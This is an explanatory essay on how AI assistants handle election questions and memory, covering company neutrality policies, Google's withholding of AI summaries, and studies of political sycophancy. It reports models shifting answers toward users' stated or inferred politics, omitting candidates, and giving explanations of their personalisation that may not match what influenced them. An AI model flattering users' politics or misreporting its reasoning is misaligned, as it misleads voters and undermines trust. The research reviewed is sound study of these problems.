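### Equal depth for different viewpoints

Anthropic has published one of the clearest commitments to balance among the large AI companies. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), it says it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". It says this is meant to help people reach their own conclusions instead of steering them.

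The principle comes from a document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. During character training, Anthropic rewards the model for responses that reflect a chosen set of values and traits. On Claude.ai, it then adds instructions on political neutrality to the system prompt, text that the model receives at the start of every conversation. Before each launch, Anthropic also tests the model with prompts from across the political spectrum. A model would score poorly if it defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence, almost exactly as in the slanted answer imagined for the Texan.

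However, Claude could follow Anthropic's principle of treating viewpoints equally and still break the uniformity rule, which requires the same answer for every user. It could discuss child care with a parent and property tax with a homeowner, treating both candidates with equal care each time. The announcement doesn't mention memory. On Claude.ai, the model would receive remembered details along with the instruction to be neutral, and only tests with memory switched on can show whether it still follows that instruction.

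Bernard finds a similar commitment at OpenAI, which says it designs its models not to manipulate users or nudge them by hiding relevant facts and viewpoints. The word "relevant" still allows tailoring, because an assistant could leave out property tax for a renter as irrelevant. According to Bernard, xAI, the maker of Grok, has no clear election policy, and he cites a newspaper report that Grok readily endorses candidates.

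One part of Claude's election help is the same for everyone. When US users ask about registration, polling places or election dates, a banner directs them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. The banner is separate from the generated text, so the model's errors and memory cannot change it.

### Leaving AI out of election searches

A company can also avoid giving users different AI-written answers by giving none. Google has tried this, on and off, for at least two years. On the day of the 2024 presidential election, Fortune (2024) reported that Google was restricting election answers in its Gemini chatbot and in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Gemini referred people to ordinary search.

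A later version of the same caution disrupted States United's study in February 2026, when lists of links replaced summaries that had averaged about 225 words. The replacement had nine words before the links, although summaries returned on some days. Spot checks suggested that other subjects still got full summaries. In June, Bernard tried some election queries and found that default Google Search still left out AI content, while Gemini and AI Mode now responded.

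That division has since become less clear. In September, Google announced that it was adding polling places, deadlines and live results to Gemini and across Search, including AI Overviews (Richardson, 2026, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). By late October, Gardner's organisation had collected answers to midterm questions from seven services, including AI Overviews (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). On Election Day, Google showed live results and news stories in place of AI Overviews, according to *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day* (Goodwin, 2026). Google Search now withholds AI answers for some election queries and on some days, while Google's chatbots mostly answer.

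Google seems to restrict AI Overviews on political topics less abroad. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, found them on nearly half of the political and news searches it examined. Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view*, a study by AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich, found them on about half of Google queries about a Swiss referendum on limiting the population to 10 million.

If a model abstains from answering, it can't slant anything, and readers go to the original sources. On Election Day, the share of people who clicked through to news publishers rose from 2.6% to 6.3%. Inaccurate AI answers are another reason for caution. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) cites a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

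Links are less helpful to people who need an explanation. States United found that the number of links per response rose from 3.7 to 9.6 after Google's change, while the share of responses whose text mentioned a state's official election website fell from 55.6% to zero. A night-shift worker with five minutes to spare may give up rather than sort through ten links.

Declining to answer can also be biased if a company does it unevenly. The Express Tribune's *Google alters AI responses for Trump and other searches* reports that a Google search asking whether Trump showed signs of dementia returned only links, while searches about Biden or Barack Obama returned AI summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss political topics against a model in their tests of bias, which puzzles Bernard. Counting refusals makes sense when a model refuses one side more often than the other, but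 a model that declines to discuss any candidate isn't taking sides, though it may be unhelpful.

Brazil's election rules require a narrower kind of abstention. Under the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), issued in March, AI providers may not rank, recommend or prioritise candidates or parties, even when a user asks, but they may still give information. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) put about a dozen election questions to seven chatbots shortly before the rule and again two months after it. The average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% to 78%.

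Meta AI went from ranking candidates in 0% of answers to 100% after Meta replaced the underlying model. The average for the other six assistants fell slightly, from 77% to 74%, so the results don't show that the ban backfired. ITS Rio also counts rankings by any criterion, so a list of front runners in polling order can count. With or without Meta AI, most answers still ranked candidates.

### An identical answer can still lean

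ITS Rio opened new accounts for its tests and started a new conversation for each question, so the chatbots had no history to draw on. They still rarely mentioned Samara Martins, Hertz Dias and Rui Costa Pimenta, three minor candidates for president. States United used ChatGPT without logging in and found no factual errors in its second round of tests, yet 88.9% of the lists of candidates for governor were incomplete. Leaving a candidate out of an answer that every user gets harms that candidate more than leaving them out of a few users' answers.

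The most serious objection to uniform answers is that they can be inaccurate or rest on few sources, even when they are meant to be neutral. *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools* (2025) examined AI voting aids meant to inform Germans neutrally before the 2025 election and found that one of them departed from the parties' own positions in more than half of cases. A Swiss study found that just 78 web pages accounted for over half of the roughly 940,000 citations in Google's and Bing's summaries.

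A lean shared by every answer may also change an election result more than leans tailored to each voter. Suppose, for illustration, that a million voters are evenly split between two parties and an answer can win over 1% of its readers. If everyone gets an answer that favours party A, A gains 10,000 votes. If each voter gets an answer that favours their own side, each party gains 5,000 and the margin stays the same. Tailored answers may leave the two camps further apart, but anyone who cares mainly about who wins should worry more about the shared lean.

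Supporters of uniformity can reply that a political lean is easier to find and correct when every user gets the same answer, as Google's trouble with the 2020 election showed. That is true of a blunt refusal, but a small difference in emphasis might go unnoticed for years even if everyone saw it. The reply therefore holds only if someone regularly measures the default answer for political lean.

Treating every user the same way can also serve them unequally. Gardner found that answers to English and Spanish questions differed substantially in accuracy, and a text written for a policy analyst won't help someone who left school at sixteen. But an assistant can use plainer language when a user asks for it, without guessing how that person votes.

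Human sources adapt to their audience too. A canvasser talks about schools to parents and pensions to retired people, and few people find this sinister. But a canvasser reaches far fewer people than ChatGPT, and the voter knows whom the canvasser works for and also hears from other canvassers, relatives and colleagues who adapt in different ways.

### If only the topics differ

An assistant could use memory only to choose which races and issues to cover, and treat the candidates alike on each. This would largely remove the concern about echo chambers, because the assistant would give no one a reason to distrust the other side. Anthropic's principle would allow it. The two Texan neighbours would still come away with different pictures of the race, but giving both the same short overview of the whole ballot would leave them with enough shared information to debate it.

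Omission would remain a problem, since the renter still wouldn't hear about property tax. Much of the worry about microtargeting would also remain, because campaigns often target by topic. They send parents an accurate leaflet about child care and homeowners one about tax, and an assistant's choice of topics could help a candidate in the same way.

The argument about hidden differences would be almost as strong if an assistant varied only the topics, because someone would have to compare many people's answers to confirm this, and users see only their own. The assistant could at least tell the Texan in its answer that it focused on housing and child care because of earlier chats and left out taxes, water and immigration. The Texan could then ask about the omitted topics, but nobody else could check whether the answer had treated the candidates fairly.

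## The case for using only what the user has said for this purpose

A compromise between tailoring and uniformity is for an assistant to use only the location and priorities that a user has given it for political questions. The assistant ignores any political leaning it could infer, says when it has used something from memory, and offers an untailored version. It also tells users like the Texan which topics an answer leaves out.

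The Texan mentioned rent and day care to get help with a household budget, so the assistant would need the user's agreement before using either in an election answer. Suppose the same person had also told ChatGPT before the spring primary, "When I ask about elections, start with housing." The assistant could act on that in October, because the user said it for this purpose. In symbols:

P(a | q, b, m) = P(a | q, b, s)

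Here a is the answer, q is the question, b is the ballot, and m is everything the assistant remembers. The new term, s, is the part of m that the user provided for use in answering political questions. Nothing else in m may change the probability of any answer. If the user has never told the assistant how to handle politics, s is empty and the rule is the same as the uniformity rule.

Using only what users have said for this purpose lets them set the weights themselves and change them later, as the Wahl-O-Mat does. It also limits the harm from bad guesses. A mistaken note about the student's politics, taken from the class debate on gun control, couldn't affect an election answer because the student wasn't asking for advice on how to vote.

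### Starting with a generic answer

Sarah Cen suggests one way to put the middle position into practice. She is the lead author of an MIT study which found that chatbots' election answers shifted when users said things like "I am a Democrat". Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, quotes her as saying that developers might want to give a perfectly personalised answer in one go, but that it could be better to start with a fairly generic one and let the conversation shape what follows: "There is value in allowing for frictions and slowing things down."

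The first reply to the Texan would then compare the Senate candidates on the main issues. If the Texan asked about day care next, the second reply would cover both candidates' positions on it in detail. Having seen the general version, the Texan would know what the later replies left out. Reporters could also check the first reply, since everyone who asked the question would get the same one.

The order matters because people tend to accept defaults. If an assistant tailors first and offers a general version afterwards, most users will probably see only the tailored one. With Cen's order, a night-shift worker who stops after the first reply gets less detail on day care but has at least seen the other topics.

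Cen made the proposal in an email to a reporter, and the MIT study didn't test it. A generic start also doesn't keep later replies balanced. After three questions about child care, a model might guess which party the Texan supports and begin to favour that party, so the model would have to treat the candidates alike in every reply.

### OpenAI's rules on objectivity and memory

OpenAI has adopted much of the middle position in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Neither users nor developers can override a root-level rule. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, while hints, including a user's history, can also override a guideline.

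By default, the model should be objective. On contested subjects, it should describe the significant views fairly, present the strongest arguments for each, and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This is a weaker commitment than the equal depth that Anthropic promises. Because objectivity is a user-level default, users can change the viewpoint, but only by asking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults like this "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that an explicit instruction keeps the change visible.

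For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI adds that customisation and personalisation should never override any principle above the guideline level. Read literally, this would rule out even the conservative assistant that Altman said users should be able to have. But OpenAI's commentary on objectivity allows users to choose a preferred viewpoint. These positions are consistent if the limit applies only to changes that the company or its memory system makes, not to what users ask for.

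These rules restrict tailoring of slant much more than tailoring of topic. OpenAI forbids the model to steer users by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", but only when the model is pursuing its own agenda, so an answer that leaves out property tax because the user rents would probably be acceptable. A separate root-level rule on fairness requires the model to ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards in similar cases. In OpenAI's example, a proof should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. By analogy, a baptism reading shouldn't affect how the model judges a Senate candidate, though renting could still be relevant to which policies it explains.

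OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the political rules in the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026, five days before the midterms. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the limit on personalisation and the other "red-line" commitments were unchanged, and that the order of authority was essentially the same.

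The October revision also added a subsection on memory, "Consider context carefully". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German guide for IT professionals, sets out its main rules. The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available" and should weigh the benefit of using a detail against the risk that it is out of date or misunderstood. It should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. Both rules would help the student with the class debate.

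OpenAI requires less disclosure about memory than the middle position does. According to KIberblick, the model should disclose an assumption or ask about it when a matter is unclear or sensitive, and should answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. But according to Mowshowitz's summary of the new guidance, the model should work context in "silently or naturally" when possible. That makes sense for recipes, where a reminder of the user's allergies in every reply would be tiresome, but a user who doesn't know that memory shaped an election answer has no reason to ask how context was used.

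The Spec also draws on contextual integrity, the idea that information suitable in one setting may be out of place in another. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. The middle position extends the idea to uses that reveal nothing to anyone else. An election answer based on the Texan's day care costs would keep them private, but it would use information the Texan shared to plan a budget.

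OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) proposes auditing such documents with software that extracts each promised behaviour, writes prompts to test it and has models judge the replies. To test the rules on memory, auditors would need to give the model memories of a user as well as a prompt.

### The father who asks to have his mind changed

The October 2025 Spec also contains a root-level ban on content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups. The model may write a speech for Candidate X aimed at a general audience, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. OpenAI says it is being cautious because its models are becoming more persuasive.

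In its most difficult example, a user who is thinking of voting for Candidate X wants to test his beliefs and asks the model to change his own view. He is 41, has two young daughters and is especially interested in how AI will shape the country. In the approved reply, the model declines to engage in "tailored political persuasion". It then offers information on AI policy and on matters that may interest a parent, followed by the general case that supporters of Candidate Y make against X. OpenAI rejects a flat refusal as unhelpful, and also rejects a reply that begins by arguing that X would be terrible for AI policy.

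The approved reply tailors its topics to the father, but not its slant. The middle position would also let an assistant use his details, since he supplied them for this question. But OpenAI is stricter than the middle position requires, because he explicitly asked for persuasion aimed at him and the reply doesn't give it to him. OpenAI's stated reason is that a campaign worker could otherwise pretend to be a 41-year-old father and collect arguments that work on such men.

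That reason is somewhat weaker for an assistant with memory, since months of ordinary conversation are harder to fake than one sentence. But anyone can open a new account and tell the assistant to remember that they have two daughters, even if they don't.

The choice of topics alone could still help one candidate, as with child care in the Senate race. One check is to change the user's details. If the user were a retired man with no children, the assistant could choose other topics, but its case against X should stay the same.

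But when a user gives no personal details and writes only "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," the approved reply in the Spec simply argues for taxes. So a father who wants a direct argument might do better not to mention his daughters, but he can't easily leave them out if the assistant already remembers them.

The ban applies to content designed to manipulate. If a model starts to favor each user's side because people reward agreement, nobody has asked it to manipulate anyone, so the objectivity default is the more relevant rule for memory.

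### One question, three answers

In October, the Texan says the cost of living matters most and asks who to vote for in the Senate race. ChatGPT has notes on rent, day care and night shifts, from which it could infer that the Texan leans Democratic. It also has the Texan's request to start with housing.

Suppose the Democrat wants to cap day care fees and fund rental housing, and the Republican wants a larger federal deduction for property tax and more drilling to lower energy prices. The text in bold comes from memory or from an inference based on it.

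| Part of the reply | Tailored | Same for everyone | Only what the user has said for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | "**With rent and day care to pay for, you would probably gain more from the Democrat.**" | "The candidates disagree about how to lower the cost of living." | "**You asked me to start with housing when you ask about elections, so I have.**" |
| Issues, in order | **Child care, rent, taxes** | Energy, taxes, housing, child care | **Housing**, energy, taxes, child care |
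| Democrat's plans | **Four sentences, no objections** | Two sentences per issue, with the main objection | Two sentences per issue, with the main objection |
| Republican's plans | **One sentence on the tax deduction, with a caveat that it won't help renters** | Two sentences per issue, with the main objection | Two sentences per issue, with the main objection |
| Recommendation | **The Democrat** | None | None |
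| Last sentence | "Do you know where to vote?" | "Which issue would you like to look at more closely?" | "I can also use the standard order or, if you agree, notes from your other chats." |

The tailored reply never mentions energy, and neither would a milder version that covered only child care and rent but treated the candidates alike.

The other two replies are nearly identical because the user stated the main priority in the question, and even the uniformity rule lets an assistant respond to what someone asks. The replies would differ far more if the user had once written, "Explain politics to me as a socialist would," because the middle position allows an assistant to follow that instruction and the uniformity rule does not.

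If the Texan agrees to let the assistant use its other notes, the next reply can explain what each candidate's plans would mean for a renter with two children in day care. They then get most of the benefit of tailoring, one message later, and know what the tailoring is based on.

### Problems with relying on what users say

Some priorities are hard to separate from party. Suppose the Texan had named "protecting democracy" instead of the cost of living. Many Americans would assume this came from a Democrat worried about attempts to overturn elections, but a Republican might mean stricter checks on who votes. The easiest way for the assistant to interpret the phrase is to guess the user's party, but it would do better to ask what the user means or to report both candidates' records on both concerns.

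A user's clear statement can also slant an answer, even if the assistant doesn't guess the user's party. The large effect of a single opinion in Miyazaki and Hall's Japanese experiment suggests this. The middle position therefore needs a rule that the assistant treat candidates alike on any issue the user names, unless the user asks for a one-sided answer.

A model may also be unable to ignore what it has read. If notes about a baptism and a hunting rifle are in its context, they may influence the reply even when the model has been told to disregard them. It would be safer for the software to withhold such notes until the user agrees to their use, which is why the last reply in the table offers "notes from your other chats" without naming any. The software would then have to recognise political questions, and it could easily miss one about tariffs and grocery prices.

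People may also find it annoying to repeat themselves. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, reports that a common complaint from people choosing an assistant is "I have to explain who I am every single time." The article also points to a remedy, the standing instruction, which a user writes once and the assistant applies to every chat. ChatGPT's free plan allows 1,500 characters, which is plenty for a sentence about elections. A standing instruction spares users the repetition without the assistant inferring anything, but it only helps people who think to write one.

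Stated preferences can go out of date too. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to return only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in the field later appeared as preprints and company white papers, and the tool filtered it out for months. This was hard to notice because "the only symptom of a rule like that is an absence". A Texan who asked to see housing issues first while looking for a flat may have other priorities two years later. An assistant could repeat the instruction at the top of each election answer, as in the table, and ask after every election whether it still applies.

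Many users will skip that line, just as they click through cookie notices. Disclosure can still be useful if only a few people read it, because a reporter or researcher could collect such lines and compare the answers that follow, but it has to be accurate. KIberblick suggests that users ask the model why it personalised an answer, but a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what influenced the answer. A software log of the notes the model received would be more reliable, though it couldn't show how much each note mattered. Given these limits, a generic first answer probably protects more people than a notice does.

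### Where the three positions part

Some of the disagreement is about facts, which experiments and audits can test. Advocates of tailoring expect memory to make political answers more useful without slanting them toward the user's own side or toward one party. Supporters of uniform answers expect memory to slant them, and fear that voters will be influenced without noticing. Supporters of the middle position assume that a system can keep remembered details out of an answer when it should, and that enough people will use the choices it offers.

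Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. People disagree about whether a company may use details that someone shared for a household budget to shape their political information, even if that person probably wouldn't mind. They also disagree about whether voters are entitled to the same account of the candidates or to the one most useful to each of them. The hardest case may be a user who knowingly asks for a one-sided answer. Respect for that person's autonomy favours giving it, but the election result will also affect people who had no say in the request.

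## How models shift toward a user's stated or implied politics

Memory can slant political answers only if models adapt to a user's politics. Researchers have mostly tested this without memory, by adding a political cue to the prompt or conversation, such as a party label, an opinion, a loaded word or a few personal details. Since remembered notes also reach the model as text in its context, these experiments can show how a note might change an answer, but not how often an assistant would store or use such a note.

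Shifting toward a user's politics is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear or to reflect their views back to them. *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* reports an early test from June 2023, in which Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 that the user was a Democrat or a Republican, then asked about presidential candidates, senators and news outlets. The prompt did not ask for tailoring, but the answers were warmer, on average, about politicians from the user's own party. The most positive description of Donald Trump, written for a Republican, left out both impeachments, while the most negative, written for a Democrat, included them. Those two were the extremes among 200 answers, so most pairs would have differed less.

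The MIT study *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea on a much larger scale. The researchers wrote 573 questions and 22 variations on each, which made 12,606 prompts. Some variations added the user's party or a demographic detail. They sent the prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November, and Kulp puts the total at 16 million responses.

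These cues affected every model's answers to some degree. In the initial analysis, Gemini models changed their answers most, followed by Claude and then GPT models. Answers changed most on questions about the candidates, election events and the significance of the election. But an answer can change without favouring anyone, for example by including information about Spanish-language ballots for a Hispanic user.

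### Loaded words, premises and biographies

To find out whether answers move toward the user's politics, researchers have to score which side each answer takes. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did this in *Framing the Narrative* with a dataset called POLI-SHIFT. They tested ten models on ten contentious topics, including immigration, gun control and the war in Gaza, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They took the neutral versions of the questions from national election surveys.

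The researchers tried three kinds of cue. For contested terminology, they wrote each question twice, once with a phrase such as "undocumented migrants" and once with "illegal immigrants". For loaded premises, a question about immigration might first mention pressure on public services in one version and migrants' contribution to economic growth in the opposing version. For user biographies, they kept the survey question the same and described the person asking by ideology, race, gender, age and education, in 2,700 combinations.

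They scored every answer on a five-point scale. For the first two cues, the effect is the difference between the average scores under the two opposing versions:

effect = mean stance (pro-side version) − mean stance (anti-side version)

Across all ten models, contested terms moved the stance by 0.74 points and loaded premises by 1.14. The scale is only four points long from end to end, so these are nearly a fifth and more than a quarter of its length. Sometimes a change of terms alone was enough to make a model support the other side:

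| Share of question pairs in which the model changed sides | Multiple choice | Free text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models, which their developers keep private | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

GPT-6 Luna accounts for most of the reversals among the closed models. It changed sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%. The free-text figure for open-weight models is uncertain, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model does the scoring.

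Reversals were rare in free-text answers from closed models, the kind of answers people read when they use ChatGPT or Claude. Premises in the question still moved those answers by 0.70 to 1.79 points. Some of this shift is expected, because an answer to a question about pressure on hospitals will discuss that pressure. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be engaging with the premise without changing its position on policy.

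Of the three cues, the biographies most resemble a memory note. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points, GPT-6 Luna's by 0.68, and the open-weight models' by up to 1.48. Stated ideology affected the answers far more than any other attribute in the biography. Its partial η², the share of variation linked to one factor after setting aside what the others explain, was between 10% and 37%, and no other attribute reached 2%.

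This comparison excludes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because it gave usable ratings for only 59% of the biography prompts. It gave usable ratings less often when the user was conservative, a difference in treatment that an average score would not show.

### When politics come out in conversation

Few people tell a chatbot their ideology before asking a question. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) therefore used simulated users who argued about politics without stating their ideology. A DeepSeek model played five characters, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. It discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccines with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Grok. Each character tried to persuade the chatbot, and ended the chat with one code word if it judged that it had succeeded and another if it had given up.

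According to *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved toward endorsing the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. That range probably exaggerates the problem, because the simulated user judged whether it had won the chatbot over, and some of its positions were mild enough for almost anyone to accept. For example, a chatbot could agree with both the mainstream conservative and the mainstream liberal on vaccines without contradicting itself. The conservative believed that vaccines can be beneficial but that governments shouldn't mandate them without accountability, and the liberal believed that medical professionals and regulators should determine vaccine safety.

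The follow-up questions are better evidence because every character asked them in the same words. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a clear no in roughly 60–70% of its replies to the right-wing populist and in over 85% of its replies to centrists and liberals. In the other replies, it typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence, so these replies were softer but not false. Its answers about the main cause of global warming and whether vaccines do more harm than good hardly varied with the user's politics.

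Both chatbots also recommended more conservative news outlets to conservatives and more liberal ones to liberals, although Grok suggested Fox News to a wider range of users than ChatGPT did. Grok recommended the economist Thomas Piketty only to the progressive activist, and 66% of ChatGPT's recommendations of George Orwell went to the right-wing populist. Such suggestions could matter more than a slanted paragraph, because a voter who follows them will keep reading one side's material after closing the chat.

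There is little evidence on whether the effect carries over to new conversations, which matters for an assistant with memory. Bisbee and colleagues varied the order of the three topics and measured how similar the chatbot's text was in meaning to the user's. Similarity scores averaged between roughly 0.65 and 0.80 and rose by about 0.01 with each later topic, so the chatbots may have adapted slightly more as they learned more about the user. The test covered successive political arguments by the same character, so it can't show whether a shift would persist in an unrelated chat weeks later.

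In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six systems. Simulated users revealed their view on a topic through small talk, asked a question about it, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position and shifted it toward the user's view. Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a side with almost all users. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else, but it didn't adopt those users' view. Grok 4.3 moved toward conservative users' views and gave liberal users centrist answers.

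Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if it sets out both sides without choosing one, though that may be the right reply to a voter asking about a ballot measure. So the experiment shows what happens when a user insists on an opinion, which is a harder test than most election questions. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position with every user. All six readily agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so the ones that held back on politics were capable of agreeing with users there too.

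### Larger shifts for one side

A system can shift its answers toward each user's politics and still look neutral on average. Suppose it gives liberals an answer that scores 8 out of 10 for abortion rights and conservatives one that scores 2. The average is 5, the same as if it gave everyone a 5. This shift toward each user's own side is called mirroring. If answers move toward one party on average across all users, the system also has a net tilt.

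In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models multiple-choice survey questions and changed only the description of the person asking. Without any description, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan questions. When the prompt began "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view", the share rose to 85–93%. When the prompt described the person asking as a conservative Republican, it fell to 14–43%.

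If half of all users introduced themselves in the first way and half in the second, each model's average would be between 50% and 68%. This net tilt to the right would make the overall average more balanced than the answers to an unidentified user, although no individual user would receive the average answer.

The rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one by the researchers' main measure, which compares the models' answers with the full range of answers from each party's supporters. Part of the gap may be a ceiling effect, since a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel also propose that the models were already adapting to an assumed questioner. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. The models'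 replies also identified the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted to hear 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive and 19% for the conservative. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but they complicate the case for uniform answers, because a company that removes all information about the user from the prompt may still get an answer suited to whoever the model assumes is asking.

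The imbalance doesn't always favour the right. In POLI-SHIFT, loaded wording moved answers 0.74 points from the neutral baseline toward the side that liberal biographies also favoured, but only 0.23 points the other way. Grok's behaviour on abortion changed between versions; Grok 3 had accommodated both liberals and conservatives. The direction of any net tilt seems to depend on the cue, the topic and the model, so one product's results can't safely be applied to another.

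Models also mirror users' politics outside English-speaking countries. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) describes a Brazilian study by Anderson Soares and colleagues at the State University of Campinas. They tested 21 models with no information about the user, with a left-wing user and with a right-wing user. All 21 adjusted their answers toward the user's side. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B moved least, and Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano moved most.

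The answers for left-wing and right-wing Brazilians differed more on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions, perhaps because developers have added safeguards on the last three. The slanted answers were factually correct but left out facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's view.

### Why models move toward the user

The usual explanation is a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Timoneda describes it, a model first learns to predict text and then learns from examples to follow instructions. It then writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and developers adjust the assistant to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If these people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward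 model will learn to score agreement highly, and the assistant will learn to agree with users.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates users who state an opinion from users who give only an identity. A model can agree with a stated opinion, but if it has only an identity, such as a party label, it has to rely on a stereotype of what such a person believes. A memory system could store either kind of information, and identity leaves more room for error. For instance, a Republican who supports abortion rights might get an answer written for a Republican who opposes them.

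Causes other than human ratings are also plausible. People who write "illegal immigrants" often go on to argue for stricter border control, and a model trained on their writing may pick up the association before anyone rates its answers. A model may also treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel think this almost certainly explains some of the shift they found, but not all of it. The contrast between abortion and pizza suggests that developers' rules matter too. Soares's team found that a model's size alone did not explain how far it moved.

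None of these experiments can distinguish between the causes, because they all test finished models. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say that researchers would need to compare versions of the same model from different stages of training. Knowing the cause would help predict how memory affects a model's answers. A note that merely records a user's party should have less effect than a prompt that begins by stating it if models mainly follow what they take to be instructions, but it could have just as much effect if they have learned to please the user.

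### Why announcing an ideology may overstate the effect

Real users seldom describe their politics the way simulated users do. Bisbee and colleagues searched several hundred thousand conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with OpenAI's models, and found only 3 users who called themselves conservative and 39 who called themselves liberal. WildChat's users are not typical of the public, but Dash and colleagues also found very few political opinions in ChatGPT's saved memories.

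An announcement also puts the user's politics right beside the question, which suggests to the model that they are relevant. In an assistant with memory, a similar fact may be one of dozens of notes, or the system may not retrieve it. Many of the experiments also ask for the model's own view or force it to pick an option, but a model can fully answer a question about what two Senate candidates propose on housing without taking a position.

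The characters in *AI Pandering* never named their ideology, but they expressed it more clearly and consistently than most people would, so Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as a ceiling. They also looked for a weaker version of the effect in 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, using 60 pairs of partisan terms such as "death tax" and "estate tax". They scored the user's and the chatbot's language from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). A one-point increase in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point increase in the chatbot's. This shows that chatbots repeat some of ordinary users' partisan vocabulary, though repeating a term like "death tax" may only serve to make the reply easy to understand.

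Someone who regularly debates politics with an assistant may see a larger shift than a test with one question would predict. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared how models responded when users asked for an opinion and when users argued for one, across 38 topics. Llama 4 Maverick was sycophantic on 34.2% of the topics when users asked and on 94.7% when they argued. Nearly every other model also became much more sycophantic when users argued.

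### Personal details that never mention politics

Most of the Texan's notes don't mention politics. The worry is that such notes gradually change the slant of the answers without giving the user any reason to suspect it (silent ideological drift).

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. Seven open-weight models adopted 200,000 invented personas, which described people's roles, backgrounds and interests, and responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. Before the researchers added any ideological labels, the largest models' results covered up to 49% of the test's two-dimensional map, compared with 14–35% for the smallest models. However, a model playing a farmer is supposed to sound like one, so these results may not show how it would answer when advising a farmer. With so many personas,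 a few unusual ones can also widen the spread considerably, which makes it weak evidence about the typical user.

The POLI-SHIFT biographies are a better guide because they described the user, not the model. In those tests, race, gender, age and education made little difference. But the biographies contained far less information than months of chats do, and *AI Pandering* gives another reason for caution. It found that ChatGPT recommended health-food restaurants disproportionately to the most left-wing character. If a model associates left-wing politics with health food, it may also treat a request for a vegan menu as a sign of how someone votes.

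Timoneda tested something close to this with simulated users who revealed their views on abortion and then asked about gun control, which hadn't come up before. The systems could generally place these users correctly on a scale from left to right, but only Grok extended its accommodation to gun control. Those users had expressed a political opinion, while the Texan's notes contain none, so a single detail such as the day care costs would probably shift an answer very little. Finding out whether many such details add up to a larger shift would require studies that use real chat histories or the products' built-in memory.

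## What memory does to political answers in practice

A few research teams have run such tests. In the most realistic one, ChatGPT's memory moved election answers only slightly toward users' own parties. Smaller, more artificial studies help explain how such a shift happens and when it might be larger.

### Planting views in ChatGPT's memory

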